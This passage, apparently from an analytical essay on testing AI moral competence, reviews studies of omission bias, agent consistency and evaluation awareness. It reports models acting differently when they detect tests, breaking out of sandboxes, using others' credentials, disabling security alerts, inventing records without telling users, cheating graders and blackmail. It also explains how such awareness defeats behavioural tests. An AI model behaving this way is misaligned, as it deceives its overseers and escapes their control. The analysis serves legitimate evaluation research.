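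In a second study, with 490 people, Cheung and colleagues found the same bias. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias the people didn't have. Suppose a woman asks whether she should report a colleague, and later asks whether she should keep quiet about him. A model that answers "no" both times has advised her to keep quiet and then to report him.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tested eight models on a larger set of 218 cases, each in two versions. In one case, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, he is waiting for your instruction, and the question is whether to have him do it. In the second, he is about to do it, and the question is whether to stop him. Answering "no" leaves the deer suffering in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second, so a model that answers "no"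 to both does not consistently favour either outcome. The table shows how often each model answered "no" to both versions, answered "yes" to both, and favoured the same outcome in both.

| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Same outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
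| Qwen3.5-9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

A model answering at random would favour the same outcome half the time, so Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B did slightly worse than chance. In each of the first three families, the larger model (the one with more parameters, shown in billions in its name) was much more consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias, but it often made the opposite mistake and was less consistent than Llama-3.1-70B, so the first column alone isn't enough to judge a model. Similarly, when Lee and colleagues asked models to consider moral principles before answering, omission bias fell, but some models moved towards answering "yes" to both.

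These cases are also unusually hard. The researchers began with 680 cases, got usable pairs of versions for 657, and kept those on which a language model gave conflicting answers when it played different moral philosophers, such as a Kantian and a utilitarian. The eight models averaged about 30 per cent omission bias on the chosen cases, but 17 per cent on cases picked at random from all 657. Because doing nothing always means answering "no", the results in the table could reflect reluctance to act, the habit of saying "no" that Cheung and colleagues found, or both.

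Haas and colleagues cite a finding that models gave opposite answers to moral questions depending on whether they picked from multiple choices or answered freely. Oh and Demberg found that new labels for two cases could change a verdict, and they conclude that earlier claims about models' moral judgements can't be upheld. Most of the studies above used forced choices, so their figures may not reflect how the same models would answer in an ordinary conversation.

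A model may give different answers to the same question, so asking it once may not show how it usually answers. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports the results of asking two OpenAI models about the runaway trolley 1,000 times. GPT-4o advised pulling the lever 41.5 per cent of the time, advised against it 30.7 per cent of the time, and mostly avoided a clear answer in the rest, while o1-mini advised pulling it 99.2 per cent of the time. GPT-4o was more consistent about whether to push a man off a footbridge, answering "no" 89 per cent of the time and never "yes". On that question, o1-mini answered "yes" 40.1 per cent of the time and "no" 19.4 per cent, and often refused to answer.

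### Tests that need no answer key

The moral features a model notices may change less than its verdicts do. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, also co-written by Kilov, tested eight leading models from early 2026 by asking them to list every morally relevant feature in each of 1,000 short cases. The researchers then asked again after adding irrelevant details, an unrelated earlier conversation, or one of Shaw and colleagues' stories.

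To compare the lists, they used a program that turns text into a long row of numbers, giving similar rows to texts with similar meanings. Similarity between rows can range from −1 to 1. Lists for unrelated cases averaged 0.61, which served as the floor. Lists for the same case with and without noise averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, depending on the model. The measure can detect failure, because a tiny model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, scored at or below the floor in several conditions. The noise changed how many features most of the leading models listed, but apparently not what the lists were about.

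An average like this can hide an important omission. Suppose a model lists ten features of a case, and nine of them have close matches after the noise, at 0.85 each. The tenth, that the flatmate gave his permission only under threat, should decide the case, but it is missing from the new list, and its closest match scores 0.60. The average drops only from 0.85 to 0.825, still far above the floor. It would also help to know how similar two lists are when a model sees the same clean case twice. If they score 0.84, the noise had almost no effect, but if they score 0.95, it had some.

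*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song and colleagues, 2026) used a different test, which also needs no list of right answers. Suppose an assistant is asked which of two wrongs is worse, and it judges unkindness worse than dishonesty and dishonesty worse than disloyalty. If it is ranking the three, it should also judge unkindness worse than disloyalty, a requirement called transitivity. If it instead judges disloyalty worse than unkindness, its choices form a cycle, and no set of numbers for how bad each wrong is could produce them. The three doctors who voted on the kidney had this problem as a group, whereas here a single assistant has it.

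The researchers used violations of seven values: authority, emotional care, physical care, fairness, liberty, loyalty and sanctity. These make 21 pairs, which they wrote at six levels of severity and in two orders. Each of five models therefore faced 12 sets of choices, for 60 sets in all. The researchers didn't need to repeat questions, because they could read the probability that a model's answer would begin with "1" or "2".

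In 36 of the 60 sets, a single ranking matched the model's more likely choice in every pair. Only 8 sets passed a stricter test, which required the model to follow the ranking with a probability of at least 90 per cent in every pair, and 6 of those 8 came from GPT-5.2. The researchers also tested whether the model was switching between several rankings, but that explanation fitted only 13 sets.

This is far more structure than chance would produce, although Wasson and colleagues present it as weak and unstable. Only 5,040 of the 2,097,152 possible ways to choose in 21 pairs fit a ranking, so a model choosing at random would pass the easier test about once in 400 sets. The instability is more worrying, because swapping which wrong came first in each pair changed the ranking, or the failure to have one, in 26 of 30 comparisons. In one set, xAI's Grok went from treating physical harm as the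 worst of the seven wrongs to treating it as the second least bad.

The problem disappeared when the researchers averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models then had a neat ranking, with physical harm worst and disloyalty least bad, much like most people's. But for three of those four, the ranking matched none of the model's separate sets. An invented example shows how this can happen. The figures are the probabilities that a model judges the first wrong worse than the second.

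| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unkind worse than dishonest | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Dishonest worse than disloyal | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Disloyal worse than unkind | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.35 |

The model's preferences form a cycle in set 1 and the reverse cycle in set 2. Averaging the results gives a consistent ranking, but the model didn't follow that ranking in either set.

A model can also pass without weighing anything. If the tester always lists unkindness before dishonesty and dishonesty before disloyalty, a model that always picks the first wrong listed will appear to have a consistent ranking, but that ranking will reverse when the tester reverses the order. Even a ranking that survives this check may be bad. A model that always judged disloyalty worse than killing could be transitive and still give terrible advice to a man whose brother had asked him to kill a witness.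 Consistency is useful because it makes such a model's mistakes easier to predict, but it doesn't make them less serious.

The models in this test had to answer without reasoning first. A model that reasoned first might do better, as in Shaw and colleagues' study, or might only write a good justification for a choice that still depended on the order. Human raters had also decided which value each wrong violated and how severe it was, and a model might judge those things differently.

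### When the model has to act

An AI agent is a model that can do things through software, such as sending messages or entering commands. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* tested nine models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent monitors a chemical plant with a growing leak. An engineer asks it to enter a code that will stop the leak, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. In another, the agent must decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer. In the third, a customer of a financial company asks what happens to her data, and the agent can either tell her or send her a link to the privacy policy, which is what the company prefers.

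The researchers wrote each situation in five different wordings with the same facts, and at five levels of seriousness. The leak, for example, ranged from a contained breach to one that would poison a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times. In further runs they added facts that made one choice clearly right, such as the manager giving permission. Each model got four scores:

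- **stability**, which is 1 if rewording makes no difference to how often the agent acts, and lower the more difference it makes
- **monotonicity**, the overall change in how often it acts as the stakes rise, divided by the total of all the changes along the way
- **decisiveness**, which is 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*) if the agent acts in a proportion *p* of runs, averaged over the five levels
- **Pareto viability**, which is 2*c* − 1 if it makes the right choice in a proportion *c* of the clear cases.

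If an agent acts in 20, 40, 60, 50 and 70 per cent of runs as the stakes rise, the rate rises by 50 points overall, while the individual changes, up and down, add up to 70 points. Its monotonicity is 50 divided by 70, or about 0.71, before a small correction for chance. An agent that acts 90 per cent of the time has a decisiveness of 0.64, and one that acts half the time has a decisiveness of zero. The overall score is the fourth root of the product of the four numbers, so it is zero if any of them is zero.

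Rewording had a large effect on how often the models acted. At one level of seriousness in one job, Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate of acting varied by 99 percentage points across the five wordings. The largest gap was 97 points for GPT-5.4 and 46 for Mistral Large, the least affected model. Chance can't explain gaps this large, since five batches of 100 runs would rarely differ by more than 20 points if the wording made no difference. But each figure is the largest of 15 results for that model, so a typical rewording had less effect. Earlier studies that the paper cites found similar effects. In one, calling an agent "the AI system" instead of giving it a name changed its rate of blackmail more than removing the conflict that gave it a motive did.

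The agents responded to the stakes. In 22 of the 27 combinations of model and job, monotonicity was at least 0.9, meaning that behaviour either moved steadily in one direction as the stakes rose or stayed the same. Claude was unlikely to be responding only to surface wording, because it recommended the more expensive plan to the elderly customer 96 per cent of the time when the plan cost a little more and 2 per cent of the time when it would have taken half her monthly pension.

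Success in one job did not predict success in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.99 on the chemical leak but 0.21 on the data question, where most models acted almost at random. Only Claude and Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, did well on the data question, scoring 0.81 and 0.80. Claude told the customer about her data almost every time, while Kimi sent her the link in 85 to 90 per cent of runs. The test deliberately rewards either approach if the model follows it consistently. But Claude was sometimes too consistent, insisting on telling the customer the details even after the legal team had warned that the company's internal documents contained errors and she had said she would prefer to read the policy herself.

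Three of the nine models, GPT-5.4, GLM 5.1 and Qwen 3.6 Plus, were also tested on listing moral features. The content of their lists hardly changed when researchers added noise, but in this study rewording changed how often they acted by up to 97, 86 and 55 percentage points, respectively. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different situations and different kinds of irrelevant change, but it fits Lazar's distinction between knowing which reasons there are and being disposed to act on them. If this holds up, a model's good written analysis of a case is weak evidence of what it will do in that case.

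Shaw and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Shen and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, that tested directly for a gap between what models claim to value and what they do, and found one. Wasson and colleagues cite evidence that the values models report don't predict their later judgements. MASK similarly found that models that did well on tests of truthfulness still lied under pressure.

The gap between what a model says it values and what it does is hard to measure if its conduct depends on wording. Suppose a model says that openness with customers matters a great deal, but answers a question about data in 95 per cent of runs with one wording and 10 per cent with another. A researcher who used the first wording would report that the model lives up to its stated values, and one who used the second would report that it doesn't. When it doesn't answer, the model may also be following an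 instruction it has reason to follow. An employee who believes in openness and still sends a customer to the official policy isn't necessarily betraying her values.

### Whether people and newer models do better

People are inconsistent too. Many would pull a lever to save five people but wouldn't push a man off a bridge for the same result, and *A moral Turing test* reports that two early OpenAI models showed the same kind of shift. People's moral judgements also change with the order of the cases and the wording of the question. We don't usually conclude from this that people lack moral competence, so it would be unfair to conclude that a model lacks it because its score shifts by a few points.

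But the effects in models are sometimes larger. Cheung and colleagues gave people and models the same dilemmas and found more omission bias in the models, as well as the habit of answering "no". Maximilian Maier, one of the researchers, said in PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that people should not rely uncritically on models' advice. Wasson and colleagues think it is still unsettled whether the order of the options affects models or people more. Critics also question the experiments behind some of the human findings, such as the effect of the cinnamon rolls. The agent study didn't test the same five wordings on people, so we don't know how far a human clerk's decisions would have moved, though a shift of 99 points would be surprising.

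Some evidence suggests that models are getting better. Larger models had less omission bias than smaller ones in the same family, GPT-5.2 had the steadiest rankings of the five models that Wasson and colleagues tested, and the 2026 models kept identifying the same features despite the stories that had misled small models. But the largest swings came from agents built on 2026 models, and Shaw and colleagues found that the larger model was more easily distracted in some families. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) also argue that *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*. A model that advised against killing the injured deer in both versions, and so advised stopping the friend who was about to do it, would show no omission bias, but it might still be wrong to let the deer suffer.

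One experiment could settle most of this. It would put the same models, and some people, through the same 50 new situations. In each, they would list what matters, give advice and then act. Each situation would appear in several wordings and with a few changes that almost everyone agrees are relevant. A model's good scores would carry over if relevant changes moved its actions by 80 points, rewording moved them by only 5, and its results in half the situations predicted its results in the rest. If rewording moved its actions by 60 points while its lists and advice stayed the same, written tests would be a poor guide to its conduct. The first result would still mislead us if the model had behaved well only because it noticed signs of a test.

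## Can tests show how a system behaves when it is not being tested?

Suppose the café owner's assistant goes through 1,000 trials, each with a different unsound plan, and calls every plan poor. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of 1,000 good answers in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>1000</sup>. That chance falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.003, so the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the assistant fails less than about 0.3 per cent of the time. If people then show it 10 million unsound plans, it could still fail about 30,000 times. The tester would need about 30 million trials without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that it fails no more than once in 10 million uses on average.

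These figures hold only if the trials resemble real use. If the tester wrote only 20 plans and reworded each one 50 times, and the assistant's answer depends only on the plan, she has just 20 independent trials, and the failure rate could be nearly 14 per cent. If all thousand plans are for cafés, they are weak evidence of what the assistant will tell someone who wants to open a nursery. She can fix both problems by collecting more varied plans.

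The figures also assume that the assistant behaves in use as it does in the test. Suppose instead that it never flatters owners when something suggests a test, but otherwise flatters one in ten. If every trial contains some sign of a test, the assistant will pass them all, however many are run. If real conversations contain no such signs, it will flatter about a million of the 10 million owners.

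### Why more trials may not help

Evaluation awareness is behaviour that depends on signs that someone is testing the system. It does not require consciousness. Developers often use the term more broadly, for any indication that a system has recognised a test, even if it does not act differently.

One can prove that evaluation awareness limits what a test can show. The proof concerns an evaluation regime, meaning the whole arrangement of a test: the tasks, the rules, what the system can observe and what the tester can record. Take two hypotheses about the assistant. On the first, it tells owners the truth in every situation. On the second, it tells the truth when there are signs of a test and otherwise tries to please. Each hypothesis implies a probability π for every reply the assistant might give. The probability of a whole test record is then

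P(record) = Σ<sub>*z*</sub> P(*z*) × Π<sub>*i*</sub> [P(*m<sub>i</sub>* | *h<sub>i</sub>*) × π(*r<sub>i</sub>* | *h<sub>i</sub>*, *m<sub>i</sub>*, *z*)]

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is the tester's message at step *i*, *r<sub>i</sub>* is the assistant's reply, *h<sub>i</sub>* is the conversation up to that point, and *z* stands for the signs of a test that the assistant can observe. Π multiplies over the steps, and Σ sums over the possible signs. The tester's messages have the same probabilities under both hypotheses. If the hypotheses also agree about every reply in every situation the test can produce, each term is the same under both. They then give every possible record the same probability, so they cannot be distinguished in that regime.

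A test record that is equally likely under two hypotheses can't change the odds between them. A tester who starts out thinking the first hypothesis is 20 times as likely as the second should still think so after a million perfect trials. Those trials do rule out other hypotheses, for example that the assistant flatters everybody.

The proof assumes that the test covers only some of the situations the system could meet, that the system can respond to signs of a test, and that at least two hypotheses about its values agree inside the test but differ outside it. The proof depends mostly on the last assumption, which makes the theorem close to an old point in the philosophy of science, that any finite set of observations fits more than one theory. Scientists can usually hope that more data will eventually separate the theories, but here more data of the same kind never will, because the test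 itself supplies the signs. One researcher used ordinary training to make a small language model follow different policies in evaluation and in use, which shows that such a system is possible but not how often such behaviour arises by accident.

The theorem shows that a system's good behaviour in the conditions a benchmark covers is not proof of its values in general. It doesn't show that testing is useless, that a benchmark is a bad measure of behaviour in those conditions, or that a system which behaves well is probably deceiving anyone.

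A system can behave differently in tests and in use only to the extent that it can detect the difference between them. Suppose tests and real conversations are mixed in equal numbers, and no method could sort them correctly more than 55 per cent of the time using what the system observes. The system's failure rates in the two settings can then differ by at most 10 percentage points, which is twice the 5 points by which the best method could beat guessing. That would rule out a large hidden fault, but rare faults are harder to exclude. To guarantee a difference of no more than 0.3 points, the best method would have to be right at most 50.15 per cent of the time.

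Trials can still expose a fault if the system fails to recognise some of them as tests. If the assistant that flatters one owner in ten recognised only 90 per cent of trials, it would fail one trial in a hundred on average, and its chance of passing all 1,000 would be about 1 in 23,000. If it flattered only one owner in a thousand, at the same recognition rate, it would pass all 1,000 trials about 90 per cent of the time.

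### How often models recognise a test

In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 transcripts, half from tests and half from real use, and asked which were which. Two human reviewers did the same. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On transcripts of agents it scored 0.95, and the humans were almost always right. On ordinary chats, the best models scored between 0.71 and 0.77 and the humans scored 0.81. All the models guessed "test" too often. These results show that the models can identify many tests when asked, but not that they consider the question unprompted.

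Developers report on this in system cards, the documents they publish about a model's tests and risks. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, told its evaluators it thought it was being tested or refused to answer in about 13 per cent of cases, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, also found it better than earlier models at recognising its situation. In June 2026, Anthropic said Sonnet 5 voiced awareness of being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

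A model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on Anthropic's system card for that model, quotes the company's finding that Opus 4.6 voiced awareness of being tested less often than its predecessor. But other analysis suggested that the model could often tell tests from real use without saying so. Anthropic therefore also looks for awareness in the model's internal activity. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of the company's findings, gives a figure for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026) on the forum LessWrong, gives figures for four later models.

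| Model | What counted as awareness | Share of test transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Calling out the test or refusing to answer | about 13% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Internal signs of considering that it might be a test | about 29% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 36% |
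| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal signs linked to a choice | 43% |

Only the last four figures are comparable. For these, an investigator with tools for reading internal activity reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that internal signs of recognising the test are connected to something the model chose or did. The remaining 57 per cent of Mythos 5.2's transcripts may therefore include some in which the model recognised the test but nothing linked this to its conduct. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

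### What recognition does to conduct

Some models behave better when they recognise a test. Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after noticing one. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that added one line to a task that tempts models to cheat, telling the model that the task was part of a test of behaviour. The rate of cheating fell from 34 to 7 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, a newer model than Sonnet 4.5, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for Fable 5.1.

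The author did this work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. It covers a single, rather artificial task, and agents' responses to rewording show that changing a line can alter their conduct for reasons unrelated to tests. A fair control would add an equally long line about something else. Still, the line used in this work barely affected Fable 5.1, so the newer model was probably responding to the line's content.

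This makes some encouraging results harder to interpret. Anthropic placed its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off part of a computer, where most tasks could be completed only by breaking out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent. Mythos 5.2 shares its underlying model with Fable 5.2, and both expressed suspicion that they were being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so some of the improvement might disappear in real use.

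Recognition is unlikely to explain all of it, though. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores, 36 and 35 per cent, yet Opus 5.5 broke out in 3.3 per cent of scenarios and Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent. The comparison is rough because the awareness scores come from a different set of tests.

Other models behave worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations in real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test checked whether the models respected warnings they came across while working, and the real cases came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage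 points. Their written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 per cent of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6 to 23.5 per cent of real ones.

What the models thought the test was about mattered more than whether they recognised it as a test. They respected the warning in 46.1 per cent of test attempts overall, and in 61.3 per cent of those where their reasoning identified the purpose correctly. The rate was 22.8 per cent when they thought the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their work, presumably because a model looking for planted instructions may mistake a genuine warning for one.

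Those figures alone don't establish a cause, because the cases where models misjudged the purpose may also have been harder. But Hsu and Arnesen also ran an experiment, in which telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the right purpose or a wrong one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions. They used only six models and matched tests to real cases only approximately, so the size of the gap is less certain than the effect of the stated purpose.

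*Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a more extreme case, from an August 2026 study by Qi and colleagues at Anthropic. They deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model then cheated on graded tasks but still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot. When the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible, they could get it to do things it otherwise refused. A test with a visible grader would have greatly overstated how dangerous the model was in ordinary use.

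Neither passing nor failing a test settles how a system behaves elsewhere. As cheema complains, Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports how often the model was aware of being tested but gives little or no estimate of how much that awareness changed its behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, a reader can't tell whether to adjust the test results up or down.

A system may behave differently in tests and in use for morally innocent reasons. If it recognised a customer's records as invented, it would have one less reason not to delete them, because deleting them would harm nobody. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks it to behave consistently anyway, partly because Claude might be mistaken about whether the consequences are real. Sonnet 4.5 behaved better in tests, and Anthropic suggested that this may be because recognising a test made its ethical principles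 more salient. Similarly, a student who has just read the exam rules may take more care not to copy, without planning to fool the examiner.

Someone who wants evidence of moral competence should care which explanation is correct. If the signs of a test only help the assistant notice that the café owner would lose his savings, and it criticises the plan for that reason, it is responding to the right consideration at least some of the time, but not if the signs would lead it to criticise any plan. In either case, the assistant could let down an owner whose conversation contained no signs of a test.

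### Real use and the comparison with people

A tester can respond to the theorem by saying that she wants evidence, not proof. She starts with odds of 20 to 1 that the assistant is honest in every situation rather than only in tests, and she thinks this is good enough. Her reply is sound if she has grounds for those odds, which might come from knowing how the assistant's developers trained it or from a record of how often similar systems behaved differently in use than in tests. The results for Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 4.5 suggest that she shouldn't dismiss the possibility that the assistant is honest only in tests.

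She can improve her chance of finding a rare failure by observing the assistant in real use. Suppose that it flatters one owner in 10,000. A thousand trials would have about a 90 per cent chance of showing no flattery, even if the assistant behaved exactly as it does in use. Suppose instead that reviewers read a random 1 per cent of 10 million real conversations and recognise half of the failures they see. They would find about five, and their chance of finding none would be under 1 per cent. But the assistant would already have flattered about a thousand people in those 10 million conversations, so this kind of evidence comes late for failures that do serious harm.

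Reviewers also need to know what a good reply would have been. In a trial, experienced lenders have judged the plan, so the tester knows it is unsound. In a real conversation, a reviewer may have only the owner's optimistic description, so an assistant that praised a hopeless plan could look merely encouraging.

OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes how the company combines fixed tests, observation during training and use, and adversarial audits, in which other AI agents search for ways to make a model misbehave. During use, one OpenAI agent switched off security alerts because it interpreted a user's instruction not to send Slack messages as including them. That case would be hard to anticipate. The audits found models that used other people's credentials to finish a task, or replaced lost records with invented ones without telling the user. Each method has its own gaps. Monitors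 miss some misbehaviour, OpenAI's staff don't use its models as everyone else does, and safeguards that block an action prevent researchers from seeing what the model would have done next.

OpenAI can also test a new model by replaying real conversations, which are more varied than invented cases and make models easier to compare. But the replay is still a simulation, and a model may recognise it as one.

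A system could also behave differently within real use if it can tell which conversations someone will review. The random 1 per cent represents the rest only if the assistant can't tell them apart, and Anthropic's Risk Report accepts that models may understand how people monitor them better than researchers think. But if any conversation might be reviewed, an assistant that behaves well whenever it might be reviewed will nearly always behave well. That would give a bank most of what it wants, though the bank still wouldn't know why the assistant behaved well.

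Hsu and Arnesen's comparison offers some reassurance about fixed tests, because OpenAI reports that the models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use. In an invented example, three models might respect warnings in 40, 50 and 60 per cent of test cases, and in 65, 75 and 85 per cent of real ones. The test would understate every model's rate but still rank the models correctly.

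The same limit applies to judging people, since a restaurant kitchen may be spotless only on the day of an announced inspection. But keeping up a pretence for years takes a person effort, which often shows, while a system can respond to signs of a test without any effort. In other ways, machines are easier to test than people. Testers can run the same model a thousand times from the same point in a conversation, changing one detail each time, and they can examine what goes on inside it.

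### What evidence from inside the system adds

The theorem applies to records of behaviour. If the assistant that is honest only in tests and the one that is honest everywhere produce their good answers by different internal processes, a record that included those processes could distinguish them even if every answer was the same. Engineers can directly inspect a system with explicit norms, but researchers in the field of interpretability have to work out what the billions of unlabelled numbers in a trained network do.

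Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that the model was aware, while taking these actions, that they were transgressive. If this is right, the model had, in Lazar's terms, enough analytical competence to recognise the reason against an action but not enough practical competence to act on that reason. A tester who recorded only the action couldn't have known this, and teaching the model more about the rules it was breaking would probably not have helped.

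The result depends on the word "aware". To find a pattern of internal activity that marks deception, researchers commonly collect statements they have labelled honest or deceptive, then look for activity that differs between the two sets. The pattern they find may track deception, but it may instead track fiction, if many of the false statements came from stories, or an unpleasant tone, or the subject of lying. A detector that tracked the subject of lying would respond even when the assistant truthfully warned the café owner about a dishonest supplier. Similarly, a pattern that occurs in discussions of rule-breaking might show that Mythos 5 recognised its act as a violation, or only that the situation resembled such discussions.

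The label therefore needs validating, just as a test score does. Researchers can check whether the pattern appears in new kinds of lie and is absent from honest remarks about lying. This requires cases where they already know whether the system is lying, and they usually decide that from its behaviour. The honesty benchmark MASK, for example, would label a consistent lie as an honest mistake, and a detector developed from those labels would tend to make the same error.

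Even a well-validated detector can give mostly false warnings if lies are rare. Suppose it flags 99 per cent of lies and only 1 per cent of honest replies, and that one reply in a thousand is a lie. Among 100,000 replies it would flag 99 lies and 999 honest replies, so only about 9 per cent of its warnings would be correct. Reviewers could still use the warnings to decide which conversations to read first.

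Researchers get stronger evidence by changing a model's internal activity and observing how its behaviour changes. When Anthropic weakened the patterns in Sonnet 4.5 associated with suspicion of a test, the model mentioned tests much less often and, in some cases, misbehaved more. This suggests that the patterns had contributed to its good behaviour. Even with them weakened, Sonnet 4.5 behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained only part of the improvement.

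The result of that experiment also has more than one explanation. An assistant needs some suspicion to recognise a fraudulent supplier, so a model with less of it might misbehave because it has become gullible. Damping any part of a network strongly enough may also make its answers worse. Researchers can check for these effects by damping unrelated patterns by the same amount, and by testing the damped model on tasks where suspicion is useful. If only its conduct in tests gets worse, evaluation awareness becomes the best explanation.

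Internal evidence is most useful when the tester can say beforehand what each hypothesis predicts. If the assistant calls the plan poor because of the rent, changing its internal representation of the rent should change its answer, while weakening its suspicion that it is being tested should not. If it is honest only because it suspects a test, the reverse should happen. If someone labels an internal pattern "honesty" only after seeing which answers it accompanies, that label has not yet been tested against a prediction.

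### What would settle the question

Evaluators could test their methods on systems with known faults. One team would train ten assistants, five of which behave honestly only in tests, and a second team would try to identify those five using behavioural tests and internal evidence. If the second team knew only that there were five, it would have a 1 in 252 chance of guessing them all correctly. Repeated success would show that the methods can find the kinds of faults the first team planted. Faults that arise by accident during training might be different, so the first team should plant faults in several ways, including some that the second team has never seen.

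For an ordinary assistant, the most direct check would be to predict its failure rate from tests and then measure the rate in use. The tester would publish the prediction before release, and reviewers who hadn't seen the prediction would read a random sample of real conversations. They would compare situations of the same kind and difficulty, which Hsu and Arnesen could match only approximately. If the predicted and measured rates agreed to within a few points for ten successive models and several kinds of task, testers would have good reason to trust the next prediction. If the rates differed by 30 points, as they did for some of OpenAI's models, testers could still correct for the gap if it stayed about the same from one model to the next.

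How strongly a model responds to a line about a test may change between generations. Fable 5.1 hardly responded to the line, and Fable 5.2 responded strongly, so a correction based on the older model would have been wrong for the newer one. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison for each generation, and the conversations they need for it take place only after people have begun to rely on the model.

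## Which decisions can rest on a test result?

A bank that wants an assistant for its small-business customers has to choose on the evidence it has, because it can't wait for testers to compare predictions with real use for ten successive models. How good that evidence must be depends on what the bank is deciding. People who argue about ethical tests often leave this out, so two people who seem to disagree could both be right. Someone who thinks the hundred-plan test is good enough may want to pick the better of two assistants, while someone who thinks it is worthless may want to know whether an assistant deserves blame for ruining a customer.

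### Comparing two versions

A bank choosing between two versions of an assistant needs to know only their moral performance on the job they will do. If the old version praises 15 of 100 unsound plans and the new one praises 3, customers will probably be better off with the new one, whatever produces its answers. The test can support this choice even if it is too easy, as long as it overstates both versions' performance by about the same amount.

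Tests often don't meet that condition, and two tests of the same property can then rank the same models in opposite orders. OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 per cent of the time, and Astra never did. The UK AI Security Institute tested the same two models in simulated computer networks, where Astra completed a forbidden attack on other people's software in 29.2 per cent of runs and Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’*.

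Part of the difference may come from skill, because a model must be both willing and able to carry out such an attack. If both models had tried in 30 per cent of runs, with Astra succeeding in 97 per cent of its attempts and Sol in 21 per cent, they would have scored about 29 and 6 per cent. The institute's figures would then be a good guide to the damage each model might do, but a poor one to how far each respects limits. OpenAI's test has a different weakness. The company designed it after its agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation. If OpenAI also trained Astra to avoid that kind of mistake, its perfect score may not carry over to other kinds of mistake.

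OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports another comparison, a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own programming tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A firm that wants help with programming should probably give this result the most weight. The institute's result matters more to a firm that would let the model reach other people's systems. The attacks became much rarer, though, when the institute told Astra that anything not listed was out of bounds.

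### How good is good enough

The better of two versions may still be too bad to release. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that nobody can decide such a matter on evidence alone. No amount of evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so whoever accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough, and this depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Rudner's example, we would want much more confidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound.

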